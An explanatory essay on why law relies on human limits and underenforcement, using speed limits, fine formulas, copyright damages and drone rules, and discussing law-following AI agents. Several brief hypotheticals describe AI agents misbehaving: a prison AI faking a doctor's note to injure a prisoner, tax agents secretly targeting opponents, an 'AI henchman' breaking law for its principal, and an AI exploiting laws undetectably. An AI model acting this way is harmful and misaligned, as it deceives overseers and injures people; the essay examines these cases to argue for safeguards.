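# Why human law presupposes human limitations and underenforcement

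## What it means for law to presuppose human limits

Legislators write most legal rules for people, who tire, forget, misread forms, bend rules when nobody is looking and seldom go to court over small losses. The officials who enforce the rules are also limited, since they see few of the breaches that occur and act on fewer. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little or no human direction, may lack many of these limits, and some researchers want developers to build them to obey the law. How well existing rules would work for such agents depends on how much the rules rely on human limits.

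Speed limits are an ordinary example of the problem. Driving at 31 mph on a British road with a 30 mph limit is an offence, yet 43% of cars broke the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, and 44% did so on motorways, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025). The figures come from automatic counters at sites without junctions, sharp bends or speed cameras, so they show how fast people drive when little constrains them. The share across the whole road network is probably lower. Most of the speeding was by a small margin, with 4% of cars on 30 mph roads exceeding the limit by more than 10 mph.

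In *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences (2025)*, written for the National Police Chiefs' Council, Hatton (2025) advises UK forces to begin formal action at 35 mph in a 30 mph limit, normally with a speed awareness course or a fixed penalty, and to send drivers to court from 50 mph. Formal action starts at the limit plus 10% plus 2 mph, which gives 46 in a 40 limit and 79 in a 70. Measurement error explains only part of this margin. An approved device may overstate a speed in this range by at most 2 mph, so the police could enforce from 32 mph but choose to allow another 3 mph. Hatton concedes that the published thresholds have created a "pseudo speed limit", since many drivers now know where action starts. Forces can still prosecute below the threshold, and an officer at the roadside can be stricter or more lenient than the guidance, for example by issuing a summons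 for a modest excess near a school or only giving advice for the same speed on a well-lit road in fair weather.

The American jurist Roscoe Pound's 1910 article "Law in Books and Law in Action" gave this contrast its standard names. Law in books is the text of the rule, here 30 mph. Law in action is the rule as people experience it in practice, given how drivers, police and courts usually behave. *Underenforcement* is the regular gap between the breaches of a law that occur and those that somebody detects and acts on. Some of the gap exists because enforcers lack the people and time to catch every breach, so a driver doing 33 mph may go unseen. The rest comes from *enforcement discretion*, the power of police, prosecutors, regulators or private right-holders to leave a known breach alone, as when an officer sees the driver speeding and waves him on.

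*Perfect enforcement* is the opposite state, in which every breach is detected and punished, or is made impossible beforehand. Kolt (2026) describes the punitive form in *Superintelligence and Law*, where AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could find and penalise even the most minor infractions. Human organisations have never had the capacity to do this. The preventive form already exists in places. British law requires heavy goods vehicles to carry a device that limits them to 56 mph. In 2024, only 2% of articulated lorries exceeded their limit on motorways, and the Department for Transport suggests that the device may be the reason. On 30 mph roads, where the device has no effect, 34% exceeded the limit.

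### Three claims that often run together

The claim that law presupposes underenforcement can mean that laws are not fully enforced, that lawmakers expected this when they wrote them, or that laws work tolerably only because they are underenforced. Writers easily confuse these three claims, but each needs its own evidence.

Testing the descriptive claim that enforcement is incomplete requires counting both breaches and responses. Speeding is unusually easy to study because traffic counters record fast cars whether or not the police act. The Department reports 2.52 million fixed penalty notices for speeding in England and Wales in 2022, and for 2024 it reports 1.84 million drivers on speed awareness courses across the UK and 205,522 people found guilty of speed limit offences. Dividing these totals by the counter figures would not give the odds of a penalty, because the counters sample passing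 cars at selected sites and the totals cover all cases in a year. Still, if two in five cars exceed the limit wherever the road is clear, a few million cases a year can only be a small fraction of the offences. Most laws have no equivalent of the traffic counter. Police figures for fraud or theft depend on what victims report and officers write down, so they omit many of the breaches that the claim is about.

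The causal claim about lawmakers has force only if they counted on the gap between law and enforcement, and would have chosen different words or a different penalty had they expected full enforcement. Merely expecting the gap is not enough, since a legislator may expect many burglars to escape, deplore it, and still write the same statute they would write if capture were certain. Good evidence would be drafting papers or debates in which somebody sets a fine with the odds of detection in mind, or a record of legislatures softening rules once enforcement became cheap. Hatton's thresholds show how police chiefs adapted to a limit that Parliament had fixed long before, but not why Parliament chose it.

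Some scholarship supports a causal link. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) quotes the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who wrote in 1985 that officials adopt some rules which "neither the drafters nor the enforcers expect to be enforced in their full scope". Greenawalt attributes this to broad rules being easier to draft and administer. The mechanism is plausible, but it is a scholar's generalisation and would have to be checked statute by statute.

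The value claim is the hardest to establish. It needs a comparison of results under stricter and looser enforcement of the same rule, and an agreed standard of what counts as tolerable. Because of the word "only", its defenders must also show that no redrafted rule could achieve the same results under strict enforcement, perhaps because an officer at the roadside can respond to facts that no drafter could list in advance. If Parliament could raise the speed limit to 35 mph, enforce it to the letter and get the same results on the roads as now, the present tolerance would be a substitute for better drafting, and replacing it would take some legislative time and little else.

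In May 2021, after considering research on speed and crash risk, New Zealand Police withdrew their speed threshold guidance to reinforce the posted limit as the legal maximum. They evidently thought the known allowance did more harm than good. But officers kept their discretion, so the change removed an advertised tolerance and left underenforcement in place. It is therefore only a partial test, which counts against publishing thresholds but provides little evidence about perfect enforcement.

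In Britain, by contrast, after a speech to a roads policing conference, a chief constable had to deny any plan to pursue drivers for going a single mile per hour over the limit. Bangham (2018), in *Road enforcement must be proportionate, but the limit is the limit*, wrote that this "was never advocated", but warned drivers not to assume they would go unpunished. If a police chief feels obliged to disown prosecutions for exactly what the statute prohibits, few people can be expecting the law to be applied as written. The episode does not show whether applying it that way would make the roads better or worse.

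Kolt's case against perfect enforcement also belongs under the value claim. Kolt worries that such enforcement would crush civil disobedience against unjust laws, and that people who set out to challenge a law could face its penalties before a court had heard them. These are arguments rather than empirical findings, and their strength varies greatly with the law. They are strong for a ban on political speech and weak for a speed limit outside a school. The value claim may well hold for some laws but not others, so a general verdict on "the law" is unlikely to be useful.

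### Agents that obey and states that punish

A *law-following AI* (LFAI) is an AI agent designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. It is loyal to its principal, the person or body it acts for, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues, who develop the idea, contrast it with an "AI henchman", an equally loyal agent that breaks the law whenever the risk to its principal looks worth taking. They also use "law-following AI" to name the policy of ensuring that agents are built to follow the law, and they argue most strongly for this policy where agents exercise government power.

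Their main reason concerns fear, a human limit on which the law plainly does rely. An official who receives an unlawful order has to think about prosecution and lawsuits, but an AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who punishes a prisoner's disrespect by faking a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute. The medical staff were deceived, and a state with strong immunity could not be sued either, so nobody would be liable for the injury. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter statement of the proposal, add the example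 of tax agents that pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of having decided to. They reason that if the threat of punishment cannot make AI agents obey the law, the agents must be designed to obey it.

They also expect that the state could spend less on policing agents that reliably obey the law, and would have less reason to pry into the affairs of the people who use them.

None of this requires total obedience to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues are chiefly concerned with the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and with basic tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. They say in a footnote that perfect enforcement is undesirable, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call perfect obedience to many laws "likely suboptimal". They leave open how strictly an agent should obey, and which laws.

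Kolt takes a wider view and asks what parts AI agents will play in the legal system. The article belongs to *legal alignment*, the research field that designs AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and it distinguishes three roles:

- Agents are *subjects* of law in practice, whatever their formal status, because their conduct either complies or does not. Kolt's example is a start-up whose founder hands market research to an agent, which begins scraping websites and may breach their terms of service.
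- They are *consumers*, or users, of law when they rely on contracts and courts. The same agent might buy a dataset and go after the seller for a refund if the data never arrive, although for now it would need a human to bring the suit, since AI agents have no standing in court.
- They are *producers and enforcers* of law when they draft statutes, detect tax evasion or issue traffic citations. A Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation in 2023.

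These roles help to separate two prospects that discussions of AI and law tend to blur, a subject that obeys perfectly and an enforcer that punishes every breach. If an obedient agent drives a car, the car never exceeds the 30 mph limit. But the agent reports nobody, so a human driver who overtakes it at 36 mph runs the same small risk of being punished as before. A state that punished every breach would have to watch every driver, and the spread of obedient agents would, if anything, weaken the case for doing so.

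Perfect punishment abolishes leniency, whereas perfect obedience leaves officers with the discretion to be lenient but no occasion to use it, because this kind of leniency comes after a breach. The agent and whoever depends on it therefore bear the full effect of the rule, even where no sensible officer would have enforced it.

The two prospects would have much the same result if obedient agents came to do nearly all the driving. Hardly any car would exceed 30 mph, as under preventive perfect enforcement, where every vehicle would have a speed limiter like the lorry's. But this would happen without any legislature voting to end the old tolerance or any police force changing its guidance.

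### The tireless, the literal and the superhumanly capable

Saying that an agent "obeys the law" is imprecise even if the agent never breaks it, because what the phrase means depends largely on which human limits the agent lacks. A single agent may lack several.

Watching, filing, claiming and complying take a *tireless law-follower* almost no effort. Suppose Kolt's market research agent receives its dataset with forty records missing. A human manager would complain and move on. A tireless agent, with no more rights than the manager, can send forty demands for a partial refund in a morning and prepare a claim for each refusal.

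A *literal law-follower* applies the words of a rule without the allowances that people make for purpose and circumstance. In Britain, volunteer motorcyclists known as blood bikers carry blood and other medical supplies to hospitals. Fire, ambulance and police vehicles may exceed the speed limit when keeping to it would hinder their work. Hatton notes that blood bikes do not share this exemption, following a court ruling in November 2021. A literal law-follower would therefore keep to a 30 mph limit even on an empty road at three in the morning, when a human rider with an urgent delivery might do 34 and an officer might well take no action.

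A *superhumanly capable law-follower* stays within the law but finds and uses lawful options that people would miss or could not carry out. Kolt uses an example from the computer security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system the world's financial information and all its laws, with the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects a stream of novel exploits, some so far beyond human comprehension that nobody would notice them. Even perfect enforcement would not help, because an agent that succeeded at this task would have broken no law.

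## Penalties and limits set for people who are seldom caught

Fines make it possible to quantify the law's reliance on rare detection. To deter people who will probably escape it, a fine must exceed the harm done by the single breach that is detected. If an enforcer then starts to catch everyone, the same fine makes offenders pay many times over for the harm they caused.

### A fine that makes up for the odds

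The usual starting point is the Chicago economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

The standard formula for a fine follows in a few steps. Let *g* be what a breach is worth to the person who commits it, *h* the harm it does to others, *p* the probability that the authorities catch and penalise it, and *f* the fine. A person who cares only about the average outcome, whom economists call risk neutral, commits the breach when *g* is greater than *p* × *f*. Suppose that society counts the offender's gain as a gain, and so wants people to go ahead only when *g* is greater than *h*. The person's test and society's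 test then agree if *p* × *f* = *h*, which gives

*f* = *h* / *p*

If a breach does £20 of harm and has a 1-in-50 chance of detection, the fine must be £1,000 (£20 divided by 1/50) for the average penalty per breach to equal the harm. A person who commits fifty breaches a year then does £1,000 of harm and pays £1,000 on average. If machines begin to catch all fifty and the fine stays the same, that person owes £50,000 a year. With certain detection, the correct fine would be £20.

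That bill applies to someone who keeps committing the breaches. Most people would stop, but stopping also causes a loss. Suppose one of these breaches is worth £300 to someone. Under the old odds, they would commit it because the expected fine was only £20, and by the formula society would be £280 better off. If a £1,000 fine were certain, they would not commit it, and society would forgo that £280.

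People with the same number of breaches would also pay very different amounts. At odds of 1 in 50, about 36% of those with fifty breaches in a year would pay nothing, about 37% would pay one £1,000 fine, and the rest would pay £2,000 or more. Certain detection with a £20 fine would treat them alike. This is an argument for strict enforcement, provided the fine is reduced accordingly.

Becker wrote that if the only aim were to make the punishment fit the crime, the state could push detection close to certainty and set the punishment equal to the harm. He objected that this would be expensive. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state, so a government can save by catching fewer people and fining them more. If offenders are risk-neutral, the model sets no limit on this tradeoff, and the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. The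 model does set a limit if offenders enjoy risk, because they then respond more to the chance of being punished than to the size of the penalty. Becker read the available American studies of seven major felonies as suggesting that offenders do respond this way.

George Stigler, Becker's colleague at Chicago, argues in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), first published in 1970, that cost is society's one decisive reason not to enforce laws completely. With enough policemen, the state could identify almost every speeding car. It does pursue a few famous crimes that hard, and Stigler mentions the great train robbery in England and the assassination of Martin Luther King, but no government would spend so much on ordinary offences.

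Stigler also explains why small offences do not carry ruinous fines, as the bare formula might suggest. Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence, or they stop discouraging the worse one. A thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Stigler also counts the conviction of innocent people as a cost, partly because people who may be punished anyway have less reason to avoid the crime. He doubts that society places any positive value on what an offender gains from murder, rape or arson. If he is right, the formula applies less widely, because penalties cannot deter too many offences of a kind that society wants to eliminate. Oversized fines are then a problem mainly for offences like speeding, late filing and bad parking, which a society can tolerate in small amounts.

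Cheap surveillance weakens Stigler's argument from cost but not the other arguments. A camera costs less per offence than a policeman, and an AI agent that reads tax returns might cost even less. But mistaken penalties increase with the number of cases.

### One professor's ordinary day

In *Infringement Nation* (2007), the American law professor John Tehranian works out what full enforcement of copyright law would mean by adding up the liability of a hypothetical colleague called John over one day. Mises Wire's *We are all copyright criminals* describes that day. John's email program copies other people's messages when he replies to them. He hands out three new articles in class, doodles the Guggenheim Museum in a faculty meeting, reads students a poem by E. E. Cummings and sends his family five football photographs that a friend took. At the pool he reveals a tattoo of a cartoon character.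 In the evening he films friends singing "Happy Birthday" in a restaurant with a painting on the wall, and he reads a magazine made up of other people's notes and drawings.

American copyright owners can claim *statutory damages*, a sum within a range fixed by statute, without proving their losses. Tehranian applies the maximum of $150,000 to every item. The last column below uses the ordinary minimum of $750 instead.

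| Items | Number | At $150,000 each | At $750 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and drawings in the magazine | 50 | $7,500,000 | $37,500 |
| Emails | 20 | $3,000,000 | $15,000 |
| Photographs | 5 | $750,000 | $3,750 |
| Legal articles | 3 | $450,000 | $2,250 |
| Building, poem, cartoon character, song, painting | 5 | $750,000 | $3,750 |
| Total for the day | 83 | $12,450,000 | $62,250 |

Multiplied by 365, the daily total becomes Tehranian's headline figure of $4.544 billion a year, for a man who never touches file-sharing.

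The total rests on doubtful assumptions. Statutory damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 per work, with a ceiling of $150,000 for wilful infringement, and an innocent infringer may owe as little as $200 (Sprigman, 2024). Using the $750 minimum instead of the $150,000 maximum would divide the total by 200. Since repeating an infringement of the same work does not add another award, multiplying by 365 assumes that John infringes eighty-three new works every day, although his tattoo does not change. Three-fifths of the total comes from a single magazine, on the theory that reading it makes John a contributor to the publisher's infringement. Tehranian concedes that fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying, might protect John, and it would surely cover a doodle. Section 412 of the Copyright Act reduces the total further, because it generally denies statutory damages to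 owners who had not registered the work before the infringement began, and hardly anyone registers an email.

Even so, a professor who owed the minimum on a tenth of these items would have to pay about $6,000 for a day on which he did nobody noticeable harm. Such a law is tolerable for John because copyright owners almost never pursue people like him. The example is much less relevant to large-scale piracy, which can do serious harm and against which owners might have good reason to want more enforcement than they get.

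### What legislators did when cameras took over the watching

Speed cameras show more directly how lawmakers react when violations become easy to detect. State law lets New York City run them in up to 750 school speed zones (New York State Senate, *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply*, 2025). The car's owner normally pays, whoever was driving, but only if the car was going more than 10 mph over the limit. The penalty cannot exceed $50, plus up to $25 for failing to respond to the notice. It does not count as a conviction, stays off the driving record and has no effect on insurance. The legislature still calls the scheme a demonstration programme and has set it to expire on 1 July 2030.

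For drivers stopped by an officer, the New York Vehicle and Traffic Law (*NY CLS Veh Tr 1180*, 2025) sets a fine of $45 to $150 for an ordinary speeding conviction at up to 10 mph over the limit, a range in which cameras don't trigger fines. A driver whom an officer catches at 8 mph over can therefore pay three times as much as the owner of a car that a camera records at 25 mph over. The original camera law of 2013 allowed only 20 zones and had the same $50 cap, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Cuomo Signs Speed Cam Bill Into Law* (2013). The legislature has since multiplied the zones but kept the cap at $50, while inflation has reduced its value.

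California started a decade later with nearly the same numbers. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) created a pilot programme in which cameras photograph cars going at least 11 mph over the limit, according to the code on FindLaw. The owner pays a civil penalty of $50 for 11 to 15 mph over and $100 in the next band, but receives no points and does not risk losing the licence. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) describes one state programme that issues only warnings for its first 60 days and also issues only a warning for a car's first violation at 11 to 15 mph over. The legislature extended cameras to highway work zones in *Assembly Bill No. 289* (2025), and the resulting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, keeps the 11 mph threshold and the $50 starting penalty.

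The causal claim needs evidence that legislatures softened rules once enforcement became cheap, and these statutes come close to providing it. But they fit the formula only loosely. If cameras had raised the odds of a penalty from 1 in 50 to near certainty, a $50 penalty would imply an earlier fine of $2,500, far above the ordinary scale. There are also more ordinary explanations for the low penalty. A camera records the number plate, so a heavy penalty would often fall on someone who was not driving, and the New York statute directs the city to avoid pictures that identify the driver. The $50 cap also matches the one for the city's existing red-light cameras, on which the speed programme was closely modelled, so legislators may simply have copied a figure that motorists already tolerated.

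The 10 mph tolerance is better evidence. Legislators could have enforced the posted limit, but they wrote into the statute the kind of leeway that officers give at the roadside. Doubt about who was driving does not explain why a driver caught on camera at 8 mph over the limit gets no ticket. The tolerance is also several times the 2 mph measurement error that British police allow for at urban speeds.

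Cameras do seem to slow traffic. *CA AB550*, an earlier California bill, cites a 2017 review by the National Transportation Safety Board, which found that camera programmes lowered average speeds, the likelihood of driving more than 10 mph over the limit and the likelihood that a crash caused severe injury. Those findings do not compare programmes that have an allowance above the limit with programmes that have none, so they cannot show whether the allowance does any good.

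European legislators went further towards preventing speeding, without making it impossible. EU Regulation 2019/2144 requires new cars to have *intelligent speed assistance*, which works out the local limit from road signs or map data and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The rule has covered all newly registered cars since July 2024. Manufacturers can use a sound, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or an automatic reduction in power. But Article 6 requires that drivers be able to exceed the prompted speed and to switch the system off, although it comes back on when they next start the car.

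The override may reflect a decision to leave room for breach, but worry about errors could explain it just as well. The car's system has to identify a limit that changes from street to street, and it will sometimes misread a sign. Limiters on lorries, which enforce one fixed top speed, have no override. In either case, the override helps only a driver who is willing to use it, and an obedient agent that knew the limit would not use it.

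### Limits taken from the traffic

Engineers base some speed limits on how fast people already drive, so these limits depend on drivers' disobedience even before anyone sets a fine. In the *85th-percentile method*, long the usual practice in the United States, engineers measure cars in free-flowing traffic and find the speed that 85% of them do not exceed. They then post a limit close to that speed, normally a multiple of 5 mph. If 85 out of 100 cars travel at 43 mph or less, the limit would be 45 mph.

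Supporters of the method argue that most drivers choose a sensible speed, so the law should target only the fast minority. Critics reply that wide, straight roads encourage people to drive faster than is safe for pedestrians, and that each survey can then justify a higher limit. The 2023 edition of the federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* lists measured speeds as one factor among several, along with crash history and the road's surroundings. British 30 mph limits do not follow the method, since 43% of cars exceed them on clear roads, which puts them at about the 57th percentile.

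Setting a speed limit from the 85th percentile speed works only if drivers are willing to ignore the existing sign. On a road with a 40 mph limit, human drivers might have an 85th percentile speed of 46 mph, which would lead engineers to raise the limit to 45. If obedient agents drove nine in ten of the cars and never exceeded 40, the 85th percentile would drop to 40, and the survey would support keeping the old limit no matter how badly it suited the road. Engineers would lose this source of information, but they could still use crash records and the road's design.

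### Did anybody work out the odds?

The formula *h*/*p* is advice to legislators, but few appear to have followed it. New York's camera statute contains no estimate of how often speeders are caught, although it requires the city to report each year how many violations the cameras record in each speed band and how many fines people pay.

Copyright offers little more support. Samuelson and Wheatland observe that American law gives little guidance on where an award should fall between $750 and $150,000, and they trace statutory damages to cases where the owner's loss was hard to prove. According to *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements*, the amount does not depend on the owner's loss, the infringer's profit or the deterrent effect, since the Act requires only a sum that the court "considers just". Judges disagree even about the purpose of these awards. *Infringement Episodes* (2024)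 cites courts that want awards to discourage infringement and others that refuse to give a windfall to an owner who suffered only nominal damage. If Congress had set these sums to offset rare detection, it would presumably have told the courts so.

One exception is the United States Sentencing Commission, which drew explicitly on the economic analysis of crime when it wrote rules for federal judges in the 1980s.

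Penalties could also move towards the formula without anyone calculating them. Becker noted that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish convicts severely while catching few offenders. He suggested that extra police and judges show up in public spending, while a harsher sentence seems to cost nothing, so governments under political pressure keep police budgets low and compensate with harsher sentences. If so, penalties may be far too high for full enforcement even though nobody estimated *p*. This is a plausible guess about history that would need checking against actual statutes.

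In *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* (2019), the legal scholar Susan Morse uses a thought experiment to show what a penalty designed to account for undetected breaches might look like when software handles compliance. Timekeeping software wrongly leaves out two fifteen-minute breaks a day that employees work through. At $10 an hour over 200 days, each worker loses $1,000 a year. One worker's claim might recover a few thousand dollars, but if the program underpays ten million people, the annual loss is $10 billion. Morse proposes that a regulator would prove the mistake once, multiply the damages by the number of workers affected and bill the software maker, who could pass the cost on through licence fees.

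This multiplier requires less guesswork than Becker's. With human offenders, the regulator has to guess how many breaches stayed hidden, but copies of one program share their mistakes, so a regulator who finds one error can often count the rest. An AI agent that means to obey the law will still misread it sometimes, and a penalty for those errors could fit the total harm quite closely. The scheme would miss anyone who does not use the software, and Morse warns that such people may be disproportionately wealthy or disproportionately lawbreakers.

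### When a price becomes a prohibition

An agent that never breaks the law pays no fines, so it does not matter to the agent whether the fine is £20 or £1,000. Oversized penalties are still a problem for people watched by machines. They also matter to the "AI henchman" that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, which weighs the risk of getting caught much as Becker's offender does. For an obedient agent, the problem is the prohibition itself, and the law professor Robert Cooter's article "Prices and Sanctions" (1984) helps explain why.

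A *sanction*, in Cooter's terms, is a penalty for doing what is forbidden, and a *price* is money that people owe for doing what is permitted. A 1985 summary in *Regulation*, a magazine that the Cato Institute now publishes, describes how people respond to each. With a sanction, the burden on a person jumps as soon as they cross the legal line, usually by enough to keep most people from crossing it. People therefore react strongly if officials move the line but only weakly if officials adjust the penalty. A price has no such jump, so people buy a little more or a little less as it changes, and each decides whether the activity is worth the money.

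Many fines are formally sanctions, but some people treat them as prices. A courier firm may budget for parking tickets, and a driver who is late for a hospital appointment may accept a $50 camera penalty as the cost of arriving on time. A law-following agent that reads the statute literally will do neither, because paying the fine does not make the act lawful.

In the earlier example, the breach was worth £300 to the person and did £20 of harm. With a £1,000 fine and a 1-in-50 chance of being caught, a human goes ahead and society gains £280. An obedient agent acting for the same person declines, and society loses that £280, just as it did when machines caught every breach. The legislature could solve the problem with machine enforcement by cutting the fine to £20. But the obedient agent would decline whatever the fine was, so the legislature would have to change what the law forbids.

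Obedience can also bring gains that the example leaves out, because real fines are often too low to make up for the small chance of being caught. If the fine were £100, the expected penalty would be £2, and people would commit breaches worth £5 to them that cost others £20. An obedient agent would refuse, saving society £15 each time. Whether such agents would do more good than harm under a particular rule depends on how many breaches of each kind people now commit. Legislatures are unlikely to know this, since few have estimated even *p*.

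Some people also obey the law regardless of the odds of being caught. In *Models of Morality in Law and Economics* (1998), Cooter links the economist's rational actor to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares only about the material consequences of breaking the law. Cooter thinks the law works best when many people obey it of their own accord. *Economic Analysis of Contract Law from the Internal Point of View* quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who similarly expected any society to contain some people who accept its rules and others who see them only as signs of possible punishment. A conscientious driver already forgoes the £300 breach. Widespread use of obedient agents would extend that restraint to errands done for people who would have paid the fine.

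Cooter advises officials to use a sanction when they know the right level of an activity but cannot measure the harm in each case, and to charge a price when they can measure the harm but do not know the right level. An obedient agent does well under a sanction, because officials have put the line where they want people to stop. Cooter's advice suggests that obedience would do the most damage where lawmakers have written what should be a price as a prohibition with a modest fine, because the agent then stops at a line that nobody chose as the right level.

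Prices and sanctions are not always easy to tell apart. Under Cooter's test, a price usually varies with the harm and does not depend on the person's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on whether the person acted deliberately. By that test the camera penalties look rather like prices, especially in California, where they rise with speed, though both states' statutes call the conduct a violation.

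A legislature could remove the doubt for some activities by selling permission openly, such as by replacing a parking fine with a charge for short loading stops. An obedient agent could then pay and go ahead. A legislature is very unlikely to sell the right to drive at 45 mph past a school, and Cooter, who holds that some misbehaviour should not be for sale, would presumably not want it to.

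## Broad rules that rely on officials to leave cases alone

An *overinclusive rule* is worded so broadly that it forbids harmless acts along with the harmful ones its makers had in mind. A 30 mph limit is overinclusive because it covers a driver doing 33 on an empty road in good light. Police officers, inspectors and private right-holders keep such rules tolerable by leaving many harmless cases alone. But their restraint helps only people willing to break the rule.

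### Why drafters forbid more than they want to stop

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treat precision as a burden on lawmakers. To forbid only harmful acts, a legislature would have to work out in advance which acts do harm, find words that separate them from the rest, and get a majority to agree on those words. Each added distinction gives members something new to bargain over. Precise rules are also harder for the public to remember. A driver can remember a speed limit of 30 but not a page of conditions about rain, daylight and worn brakes. Precise rules also leave gaps, because if a statute lists the dangerous cases, anything missing from the list is lawful, including dangers nobody had thought of.

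In "The Private Enforcement of Law" (1975), the economist William Landes and the lawyer Richard Posner argue that rules almost always forbid more than lawmakers want to stop, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and language is imprecise. Enforcing such a rule to the letter would be like punishing an innocent person to lower the chance of acquitting a guilty one. Officials avoid this by choosing which violations to pursue. In Landes and Posner's examples, police overlook minor traffic offences, building inspectors ignore violations when enforcing the rules would halt construction in cities, and air traffic controllers let airlines break overly strict rules on the spacing of aircraft. This discretion prevents much of the harm a broad rule would do, without creating the loopholes of a narrow one.

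### A thousand drone flights

Suppose a city wants to stop dangerous drone flights in its parks, where people would like to make 1,000 flights a year. Of these, 100 would each cause £500 of harm, such as by hitting somebody or frightening a horse, and would be worth almost nothing to the operator. The other 900 would bother nobody and would each be worth £20 to the operator.

The city could write a narrow rule against flying drones within 50 metres of people or nesting birds. Suppose this rule misses 30 harmful flights, perhaps because nobody thought to include horses, and the extra drafting, signs and disputes cost £2,000 a year. The city could instead ban all drones but tell its rangers to act only against dangerous flights. Suppose the rangers fail to stop 10 of these, and the sign deters operators from making 200 harmless flights. Or the rangers could enforce the full ban against everyone,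 with a fine high enough that nobody flies.

| Policy | Harmful flights that still happen | Harmless flights lost | Extra costs | Total yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 30 (£15,000) | 0 | £2,000 | £17,000 |
| Full ban, rangers select | 10 (£5,000) | 200 (£4,000) | £0 | £9,000 |
| Full ban, no selection | 0 | 900 (£18,000) | £0 | £18,000 |

The ban with selection does best here, although it still loses 200 harmless flights by people who obey the sign. Its advantage depends on the rangers' judgement. If they let more than 26 harmful flights through, the city would do better with the narrow rule. Strict enforcement of a broad rule also loses little when the harmless conduct is worth little. If each harmless flight were worth £10, losing all 900 would cost only £9,000, and even the ban without selection would beat the narrow rule.

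If obedient AI agents flew all the drones, the city would move from the second row of the table to the third, because all 900 harmless operators would behave like the 200 who stayed at home.

AI also weakens one of the original reasons for writing broad rules. An AI agent could follow forty pages of conditions on distances, seasons and horses as easily as a one-line ban, so the city could write a more precise rule. If software also helped the drafters foresee more cases, the narrow rule would cost less than £17,000. This supports the view that official tolerance is often a substitute for better drafting. However, for a long time most rules will have to guide people as well as machines, and people would still have to remember the forty pages.

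### Enforcers who keep the fine

When the fine is fixed, the formula for fines gives the right probability of a penalty as the harm divided by the fine. With a fine of £1,000, a flight that does £500 of damage should carry a 1-in-2 chance of a penalty, and a harmless flight should carry none. One rule with one fine therefore needs two different probabilities, which is possible only if the enforcer can choose which breaches to ignore. Landes and Posner reach the same conclusion with a model that includes the costs of enforcement.

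An enforcer who kept the fines would have no reason to spare harmless flights, since each brings in the same £1,000 as a harmful one and there are nine times as many to catch. Landes and Posner conclude that private enforcers would pursue every breach that yielded a profit. German website owners met this problem when lawyers sent them mass demands for money over embedded Google Fonts. Making the losing side pay the winner's legal costs would not help, because the operator of a harmless drone has plainly broken the rule and would lose. Landes and Posner saw something similar in American antitrust law, where private parties often won large sums in suits that matched the loose wording of the statutes but had little to do with their purpose.

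Courts or agencies could refuse to apply the rule to harmless cases, but Landes and Posner reply that this only moves the discretion from one group of officials to another. They also say that a public monopoly on enforcement makes leniency possible but does not guarantee it. An agency could in principle enforce every law it is responsible for, and the main reason it doesn't is a lack of money. If AI agents cut the cost of a case to a few pence, officials would be lenient only if they chose to be. An agency that funded itself from fines would then have much the same incentives as Landes and Posner's private enforcer.

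### What lawmakers expected officials to do

Budgets offer some evidence that lawmakers relied on officials to select cases, which the selection alone does not prove. Landes and Posner report that the US Internal Revenue Service repeatedly told its appropriations subcommittee that extra spending on enforcement would bring in far more than it cost, and did not get the money. They interpret the refusal as a way to limit overenforcement. According to a 1983 article on the Cato Institute website, Congress both passes antitrust laws and sets the budget for enforcing them, so the Department of Justice has to decide which cases do the most good. But low budgets are ambiguous evidence, because legislators may want selective enforcement or may just prefer to spend on things that voters notice.

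Kent Greenawalt observed in 1985 that neither drafters nor enforcers expect some rules to apply in full. His observation is more direct, but it doesn't settle what full obedience would do. The city councillors might expect rangers to leave harmless drones alone and still prefer that nobody flew, in which case obedient agents would give them what they wanted. Or they might welcome the 900 flights and have banned them only because a short rule was easier to write, in which case obedience would cost the city £18,000 a year. Greenawalt's own explanation, that broad rules are easier to draft and administer, fits the second case better.

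In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the American administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis objected that police officers were setting policy on which laws to enforce, largely out of public view. He accepted that officials need discretion, but wanted agencies to limit it, publish the policies that guide it and have somebody review its use. The published British speeding thresholds are close to what he recommended.

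Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, gives a less flattering explanation for broad rules. He thinks American criminal statutes mainly serve to empower prosecutors, whom he calls "the criminal justice system's real lawmakers". If several overlapping crimes cover one incident, a prosecutor can threaten the most serious charge and accept a guilty plea to a lesser one. Legislators can vote against crime and leave prosecutors to sort out the consequences. Stuntz calls this arrangement "tacit cooperation between prosecutors and legislators" (quoted in First Things, *Criminal Justice Reform*). Judges might prefer narrower crimes, but he thinks they have lost most of their influence.

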